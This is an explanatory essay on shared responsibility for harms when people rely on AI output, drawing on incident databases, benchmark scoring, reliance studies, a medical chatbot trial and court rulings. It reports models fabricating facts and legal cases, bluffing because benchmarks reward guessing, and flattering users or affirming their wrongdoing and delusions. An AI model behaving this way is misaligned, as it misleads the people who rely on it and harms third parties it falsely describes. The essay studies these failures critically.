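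The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page now lists generalization failure as the most common known cause, with 68 incidents. Annotators were looking only for technical causes, so such counts are not evidence that AI harms are mostly technical. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database also includes harms with no technical failure, which fall outside GMF's scope. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives, including human factors.

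### CSET's six mechanisms

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives failures of human oversight their own category. They are one of three unintentional mechanisms, along with AI failures (errors, malfunctions and bias) and integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. Hoffmann also describes three intentional mechanisms: systems designed to harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems.

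Hoffmann derived these mechanisms from a non-random set of more than 200 incidents, then tested them on a random sample of 200. An incident could have more than one mechanism. AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200, far more than any other mechanism. In 48 others, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an existing model or built one to do harm.

Separating AI failures from oversight failures is useful because testing and performance standards can reduce AI failures but won't make people better at catching errors. Still, Hoffmann writes that the two "occur at the same time", and the examples show that they are hard to distinguish.

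One example of failed oversight is an English test that immigrants to the UK took to keep their visas. The testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for others, and over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings. Two staff had to agree before the company invalidated a result, yet it invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. The reviewers failed, but the software also worked badly, since it flagged nearly every recording.

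Under AI failures, Hoffmann mentions at least eleven wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. Police acted on those matches, much as the reviewers acted on the voice software's output. Crashes involving driver-assistance systems appear under both headings. These cases are examples, and an incident could be coded under more than one heading, but the figure of 89 would be easier to interpret with a count of how many of those incidents also involved a person who could have stopped the harm.

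An oversight failure can happen without carelessness. US regulators found many crashes in which Tesla-style driver assistance handed control back less than a second before impact, too late for anyone to react. Hoffmann also describes NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. Doctors can in principle overrule the score, but many fear losing their licences if they seem to overprescribe, so they follow it even when patients need the drugs.

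### Who answers for the harm afterwards

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used the database to study how people and companies react after harm occurs. They downloaded 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025 and sorted the incidents by developer, deployer and harmed group. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one report tagged as a response. The database defined a response as an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system.

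Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Many of the others were reactions from victims, legislators or campaigners. Some were companies' answers to journalists or regulators, and these often blamed a third party or the user. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

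Incidents with an obvious party to blame did not seem to draw more responses. The same organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with responses. The second group had just 48 incidents, so the gap could be due to chance. Richards and colleagues also found no responses from big technology companies when other businesses had deployed those companies' language models, and they suggest that this arrangement may make developers less accountable.

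Their clearest example of blame moving between person and machine is the set of 41 Tesla incidents. Earlier research had found that people typically blame the human operator of an automated vehicle, even one with little control over it. But when Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, journalists blamed the company. One report noted that this was the third such crash and questioned why Tesla could supply a system it admitted was unfinished. The drivers had presumably made much the same mistake as drivers in other crashes, but the repeated crashes made the product look like the common factor.

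### What news reports can show about the user

A news report can often establish that somebody relied on a wrong answer, especially when a court has sanctioned a lawyer for it. It is much less likely to cover what the screen displayed, whether the tool gave a warning, how long the person had to check, or how many earlier errors that person had caught. Paeth and colleagues point out that editors cannot get some of these facts, and that nobody can get others, such as those in lost system logs. It may also be impossible to know for certain whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

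A system's level of autonomy is a useful fact that a coder can often get from a news story without judging whether anyone was careless. The AI Incident Database's page *Qu'est-ce que la taxonomie GMF ?* describes an earlier CSET scheme that has a field for it. "Low" means the system offers advice and a human decides and acts, "medium" means a human oversees the system's decision, and "high" means no human is involved in carrying out the action.

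The bigger difficulty is that the database leaves out almost every mistake that a user noticed. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident if nobody relies on it, which is sensible for a record of harm. Suppose one tool gives 100 wrong answers and another gives 1,000, and users accept 60 from each. If each accepted answer causes one reported harm, both tools have 60 incidents, although users accepted 60% of the first tool's errors and 6% of the second's. The counts therefore don't show that the first tool's users may need more help with checking, while the second tool needs to make fewer errors.

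News coverage further biases the data. Hoffmann warns that the database overrepresents attention-grabbing events, and the editors' interests also affect what it includes. The summer 2026 batch has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election media there and went back through the local coverage. News reports also include companies' statements, so when a spokesperson blames the user, the language model that assigns MIT's codes may treat the accusation as evidence.

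*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that aviation investigators can classify the causes of an accident at four levels, which include the organisation's influence and unsafe supervision as well as what the crew did. Specialist teams gather the evidence for those judgements, whereas for most AI incidents the database editors have only what journalists happened to find out.

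## Do evaluations test the model, the person or the two together?

Unlike incident databases, evaluations can record how many wrong answers a model gave and, if people see those answers, how many they caught. But many of the best-known tests involve no people, so they can reveal only the model's faults. Studies of reliance often give participants advice that the researchers chose beforehand, so they mostly reveal the participants' faults.

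### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Usually a correct answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to bluff, much as it does students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a decent answer that contains a fabrication.

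For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They expect some errors like this after the first stage of training, when a model learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but a developer who does this will get lower scores on most benchmarks.

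Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer now costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. So the model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining when it doesn't.

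For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which doesn't fit their formula. *Why AI keeps making up facts*, a United Nations University post, gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

To see the effect on a ranking, suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right.

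| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Guessing | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 76 − 72 = 4 |

Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this scoring because they think a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. If they are right, the people who write benchmarks and publish rankings are partly responsible for hallucination, and blaming only the model or the user leaves them out.

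The right penalty for a wrong answer depends partly on the user. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Suppose that a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct answer does good if the user accepts it, and no harm if the user catches it. If users accept 60% of wrong answers, the average wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. If they accept only 20%, the average harm equals the good, and the threshold falls to 50%. How cautious a model should be therefore depends on how well its users check its answers, which can't be measured by testing the model alone.

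### Tests for flattery

A model can also lead people to trust it too much without getting a fact wrong, for example by assuring those who have behaved badly that they did the right thing. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. The 49% is relative, so if people approved of 40% of the actions, the models would approve of about 60%.

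There is no answer key for whether somebody treated a friend fairly, so human opinion is a reasonable standard. But a model could then pass by sharing the respondents' prejudices. A high score also shows only that a model flatters people, some of whom may ignore the flattery.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues also found that even a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair things with the other person. The experiments measured stated intentions, which people don't always act on. Still, they link sycophancy, which a developer can change, to an effect on users, and a score for the model alone cannot show that link.

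### Scoring the person

In most studies of reliance, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two scores for this procedure. Both depend on whether the person's first answer was right, whether the advice was right and whether the person switched.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's advice, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept the original answer, counting only cases where that answer was right and the advice was wrong. If somebody works through 100 questions and at first disagrees with the AI on 60 of them, with one side right each time, the two measures cover only those 60.

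| First answer | Advice | Switched | Did not switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 24 (correct AI reliance) | 16 (incorrect self-reliance) | RAIR = 24/40 = 0.60 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 (correct self-reliance) | RSR = 8/20 = 0.40 |

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Somebody who always takes the advice gets an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and somebody who never takes it gets the reverse, so an evaluation needs both scores to distinguish good judgement from compliance or stubbornness.

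Neither score uses the 40 questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose both gave the same wrong answer to 10 of these, and the person kept it. The usual definition counts this as overreliance, though the advice may have made no difference. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used an approach that counts such cases as overreliance, and 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves them out. The other two measured whether the AI's influence helped or hurt. In the example, the person overrelied on 73% of the wrong advice by the first method (22 of 30 cases) and 60% by the second (12 of 20). The lower figure is closer to joint harm, because the person would have been wrong in the 10 disputed cases without any AI.

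An overall score can also hide whether people catch the model's mistakes. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

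### What happens when the model is held fixed

To measure RAIR and RSR, researchers choose the advice in advance and decide how much of it will be wrong. This is a sensible way to compare people or screen designs, but it treats the wrong advice as a given, so the scores can only record failures by the participant. A participant who accepts 12 wrong answers gets a low RSR, and neither formula accounts for whether the model should have given fewer wrong answers or made them easier to spot.

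The scores still depend heavily on the model. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people read lists of symptoms and decided whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Everyone used two AI tools, one trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on far too many dengue cases. The researchers picked 60 pieces of advice from each tool, 30 right and 30 wrong, so that the tools looked equally accurate and differed only in their pattern of mistakes.

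With the balanced tool, participants had an average RAIR of 0.55 and an average RSR of 0.58. With the dengue-heavy tool, the same people scored 0.12 and 0.75. They had read beforehand that dengue was very rare in Europe, so when the tool kept diagnosing it, many probably noticed that something was wrong and stopped following its advice, even when it was right. A researcher who tested only the dengue-heavy tool would have concluded that these people were stubborn.

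Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, although the tools made mistakes in only 18% and 27% of test cases. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to calculate RSR, but people who see a mistake every other time are likely to be more alert than people who see one a week. Participants in such studies are also rarely people who do the work in question. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI.

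Both scores also require the person to have an answer before seeing the AI's. Someone who asks a coding assistant which package to install often has no package in mind, so they have nothing to switch from or stick to. An evaluator studying the false package names could count how many programmers ran the command but couldn't calculate either score.

### The Oxford trial

A trial led by the University of Oxford tested models alone, then people using the models, on the same tasks. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each read up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined being the patient. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

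Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four others listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, most often the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

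| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

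The control group chose a course of action about as well as the people given a chatbot, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. On this evidence, using the chatbot made people worse at naming a relevant condition than looking it up themselves, even though the chatbot could nearly always name one.

The first three rows of the table show where information was lost. On average, models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. That 26-point drop occurred before participants could accept or reject the right answer. The rate fell by more than 34 further points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

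Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. These omissions are hard to blame on the participants alone, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Doctors ask questions for this reason, and the models could have asked more questions too.

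The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as it received more information. Another model recommended an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in the UK.

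The participants had a difficult choice, even though the loss at the end looks like a failure to recognise good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, a slightly higher share than among the models' suggestions. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions each on average, which lowered their chances because one match was enough and wrong guesses carried no penalty. They might have picked the right condition more often if they had been more careful, or if the models had said clearly which one was most likely.

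Bean and colleagues describe their result in two ways. In the paper's abstract, they identify "user interactions" as the challenge, but on their project page they write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors". The abstract fits the evidence better, because the same chatbots identified conditions well when they had all the facts, although even then they chose the right course of action only 56% of the time.

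### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

Trials with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked two substitutes. One was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They took the 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that a model could score above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the scenario right.

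The other substitute was a simulated patient, played by a second language model. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real participants did. They also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be hard for people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. A developer who relied on either substitute would not have found the problem until the public started using the product.

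The trial is limited because participants read about symptoms instead of having them, and somebody in real pain might write a fuller or more confused message. The researchers also collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since superseded all three they tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether that will help users.

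Some later work tests newer models for the skills that seemed to be missing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes tests of models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tests check, among other things, whether a model asks key questions before giving advice and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. An incomplete first message from the patient is part of the task, and a model fails if it doesn't ask about the missing symptoms. The Oxford researchers might have recorded that the user in the same conversation gave too little information.

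These tests don't involve real patients, though, and neither does *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on how urgently somebody needs care. Its introduction cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The model is plainly part of the problem, but these figures don't measure how many people would follow the advice or how many would call an ambulance anyway.

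### Coding both sides of real conversations

Anthropic, which makes Claude, can study people using a chatbot for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A Claude model rated this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and the researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

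| Type of potential | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands many decisions and actions to the AI | about 1 in 6,000 |

The definitions base a severe rating for reality distortion on what the model did, but base a severe rating for the other two on what the user did. The frequencies therefore can't show whether models or users contribute more to the problem.

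In a second, more informative step, the researchers coded the model's behaviour and the user's behaviour separately for conversations with moderate or severe potential. In cases of reality distortion, the model's most common contribution was sycophantic validation, such as emphatic agreement with a user's claim to be under surveillance. Outright fabrication was rare. Users most often sought this agreement and built on it, and they seldom tested their beliefs against other evidence. Because the researchers coded both parties' behaviour, they did not have to decide which party was the main cause.

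Anthropic's own summary of the research leans towards holding the user responsible. It attributes disempowerment to people "voluntarily ceding" their agency "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting". The company concludes that making models less sycophantic is "necessary but not sufficient" and that users need education too. This may be right, but Anthropic sells the model and so has an interest in the conclusion. "Voluntarily" is also a poor description of some of these users. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the researchers found disempowerment potential more often when users were more vulnerable.

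Actual harm is harder to see in this data. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had done something they regretted in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, since many people who regret such a message will not return to tell the chatbot.

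The ratings are also fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe conversations. An early filter also removed purely technical exchanges, so a programmer who installed a false package would probably not appear in the results.

Asking users whether they liked an answer is an easy way to test the model and the person together, but one finding suggests that their ratings can mislead. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A developer who trusted these ratings would count some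 of the worst cases as successes, and training on the ratings could make the problem worse.

### Measuring reliance when there is no single answer

Much of what people ask chatbots for can't be marked right or wrong as a whole. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user might take one paragraph of a draft and discard the rest, or reject a recommendation after absorbing the argument for it. They propose three ways to measure overreliance in such cases.

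The first is to measure reliance at more than one point. Researchers could compare a user's draft with the final text to see how much of the model's wording remained, and check whether an early suggestion in a conversation affected the user's later decisions. This would show how much people rely on a model but not whether they should, because someone who copies a correct paragraph word for word would look very reliant without having done anything wrong.

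The second is to judge reliance by its outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, for a given task, overreliance could mean relying on the model and not getting the desired result, while underreliance could mean failing without the model when relying on it would have worked. This makes it possible to study tasks with no answer key, such as career advice. But people who followed good advice and were unlucky would count as having overrelied. The judgement also depends on when the outcome is assessed, as Ibrahim and colleagues recognise. A malicious package that also did its advertised job would look like a success until somebody noticed the theft.

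Their third proposal is to record how people check an answer, such as by opening its sources or asking follow-up questions, and how confident they are in the result. Heavy reliance with little checking can be a warning sign even when the answers are correct. Researchers could also insert errors into a model's answers and plot how often people rely on the model against how often it is right. By repeating this with several models and groups of users, they could see how reliance changes with each, which a study with one fixed set of advice does not show.

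Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of harm from overreliance on language models, and attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure it. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the harm is common. The Oxford trial suggests that measuring overreliance alone would miss many failures. Many participants never saw the right answer and others saw it but left it out, so both groups could end up with the wrong result without accepting a wrong answer from the model.

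## Whom do courts hold responsible for a false answer that someone relied on?

Even when a model and its user both contributed to a mistake, a judge has to decide whether one party owes another something. Since 2024, companies have argued in Canadian, American and German courts that the person who read a false answer should have known better, and the argument has only sometimes worked.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, made the airline compensate a customer who had believed its chatbot. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who sued over an accusation that ChatGPT had made up. In LG München I (2026), the Regional Court of Munich I ordered Google on 28 May to stop making false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

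| | Moffatt | Walters | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the answer | A customer | A journalist | Anyone who ran the search |
| Who brought the claim | The same customer | The man it falsely described | The companies it falsely described |
| Did the reader believe it? | Yes | No | The court did not need to know |
| Defence based on the reader | The correct policy was one click away | The reader had plenty of warnings | Users can check the links |
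| Result | C$812.02 for the customer | Nothing for the claimant | An order to stop, but no damages |

### Who believed it, and who got hurt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused to pay.

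This was a joint harm, and the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a claim, a person has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Moffatt therefore had to show that it was reasonable to believe the chatbot.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that it was. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not, and Air Canada did not explain why customers should have to check one against the other. Moffatt had overrelied by the usual definition, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal found nothing to criticise in that. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. On its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88, and it awarded C$650.88 plus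 interest and fees.)

The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been repeating a sentence that an employee wrote. OWASP cites the case as an example of misinformation from language models, but Rivers's reasoning didn't depend on the technology. Rivers held Air Canada responsible for what was on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

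Mark Walters and the Munich publishers had not relied on the false answers, which were about them but went to other people. They could not have checked those answers first or asked a better question, so a reader's carelessness is a poor reason to make them bear the loss. The reader's judgement still matters because a false accusation does little damage if nobody believes it.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board he sat. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The real lawsuit made no such accusation. Riehl was suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had invented it, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

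According to *AI one year on* (Tedone, 2026), the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover, having conceded that the answer caused him no loss. The case is weak evidence of how a court would treat overreliance, because the only known reader did not rely on the answer. Tedone expects that a similar claim would also be hard to win in England, where the law requires serious harm to a person's reputation.

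In the Munich case, by contrast, anybody who searched for the publishers could have seen the false claims. When somebody typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026 that search produced an overview that began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices and advised readers to be extremely careful. It also linked the publishers to companies with which they had no connection. The judges in LG München I considered what the text would mean to a sensible reader and how badly it could affect the publishers' business. On that basis they ordered a stop to the claims, without asking whether any particular reader had believed them.

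### When a warning protects the company

Besides a general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes, Riehl received warnings in the chat that it could not open the link he had supplied, had no internet access and had no information about the period in which the lawsuit began, according to the think tank AEI's account of the court's order. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The judge, Tracie Cason, relied on both the warnings and his experience, so the ruling does not settle whether a standing disclaimer would defeat a claim if the reader had no other reason to doubt the answer. Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers are enough by themselves, defamation suits against AI companies have little future.

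Earlier in the case, OpenAI had blamed Riehl more directly. MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* quotes the company's argument that Riehl "misused the software tool intentionally" and spread information he knew to be false. OpenAI also claimed a "near universal consensus" that responsible users check AI output before they use or share it. A heading in its later *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called ChatGPT's answer "obviously erroneous". That description was fair on the facts, but it is an odd way to defend a product that people use to find information.

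In Munich, Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links beside an AI overview, and know they should because nobody ought to trust AI-generated information blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but said a speaker is still responsible for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers, where a front-page headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that, by Google's own account of their purpose, overviews would be much less useful if everybody regarded them as unreliable and had to read every linked page.

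In the court's view, the reader had no reason to check the overview. Its text contained no hint that it might be wrong, and readers had to click a three-dot icon to see further information about the source. Checking would have exposed the error, because the first source on Google's list was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

If courts want a reader's knowledge to count against a claim, a warning about a specific answer is much better evidence of that knowledge than a general notice. Riehl was warned that the system had not been able to open the document, which bore directly on the answer on the screen. A notice under every answer that AI can make mistakes doesn't help a reader tell the good answers from the bad.

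Tedone also doubts that disclaimers will carry as much weight as they did in the Walters case. As AI becomes more accurate, people will be more inclined to believe it despite the disclaimers, and courts will find it harder to conclude that a reasonable reader would not have taken an answer as fact. If a developer improved its model, the same disclaimer could then protect it less in court. That seems logically right to me, though no court has yet had to decide it.

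### Whether the answer was the company's own

Google's main defence in Munich was that the overview wasn't its own statement. German law distinguishes between people who directly cause a violation and those who only contribute to someone else's. Search engines have usually counted as contributors when they list other people's pages, so they have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice gave them this protection because the internet would be unusable without search, and no search company could check every page it lists.

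In LG München I, the judges gave several reasons for treating overviews differently. The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and added advice on what to do. It made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the algorithms, and it could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. People can search the internet without overviews, so the reason for protecting search engines did not apply.

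The judges also worried that the publishers might otherwise have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims, so an order against them would have been pointless. If Google had to correct only obvious violations, a company could be stuck with a damaging falsehood whenever disproving it took some research.

Google would also have lost under a milder rule the court considered, which would have required it to check an overview only after a complaint. The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, first to an email address that Google said could not process the complaint and then through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

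Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a more favourable view of Google. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume distributor objected to AI answers that mentioned its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court refused to treat these answers as Google's own advertising, because users would understand them as summaries of other websites. Grünecker prefers this approach in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and warns that treating every answer as the provider's statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation.

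The Berlin and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) points out that the Berlin answers largely stayed within the search results and linked to a source for each statement, whereas the Munich overview went beyond its sources. The Berlin case was also about trademarks, and the distributor did not accuse Google of inventing anything. The Berlin ruling is therefore a weak precedent for a company that wants to avoid responsibility for a hallucination.

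Other German courts have reached conclusions similar to Munich's. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging even though they rest on different laws, but it does not discuss the Berlin ruling. In the Hamm case, a chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website had falsely called the clinic's two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. The appeal court held the company responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had learned from, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A consumer association brought the claim, so no patient had to prove that they had believed the chatbot.

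Neither the Hamm nor the Munich ruling was final in June 2026. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026), and Google announced that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026).

The subject of an answer may matter as much as its format. An airline knows its own refund policy and a clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, so each could have tested its chatbot against facts it already had. Google had no such knowledge of the publishers, but it had the pages it was summarising. ChatGPT had neither kind of information when it answered Riehl. The companies that lost were the ones that could most easily have caught the error, although none of the courts explained its decision in quite those terms.

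### Lawyers who file invented cases

When a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, courts hold the lawyer responsible. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabrications. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

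The judge, Kevin Castel, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Castel did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool but wrote that existing rules give them "a gatekeeping role". Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule is decades older than ChatGPT, so Castel did not have to decide how far a sensible person should trust a chatbot. Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer was plainly not a reasonable inquiry.

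Castel fined the lawyers both for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them, which he found they did in bad faith. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had promptly admitted the mistake. The fine is therefore weaker evidence of how courts punish overreliance alone than people often assume.

The High Court in London was similarly strict in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), which it heard together with another case. A barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council, and a judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre involved to pay £2,000 each. In the other case, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had relied on AI tools for the research, and the solicitor had relied on the client without checking it, but the solicitor still had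 a professional duty to check.

The High Court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that the most serious conduct could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, because guidance alone was not enough. That put some responsibility on the organisations where lawyers work, though the individual lawyers faced the discipline.

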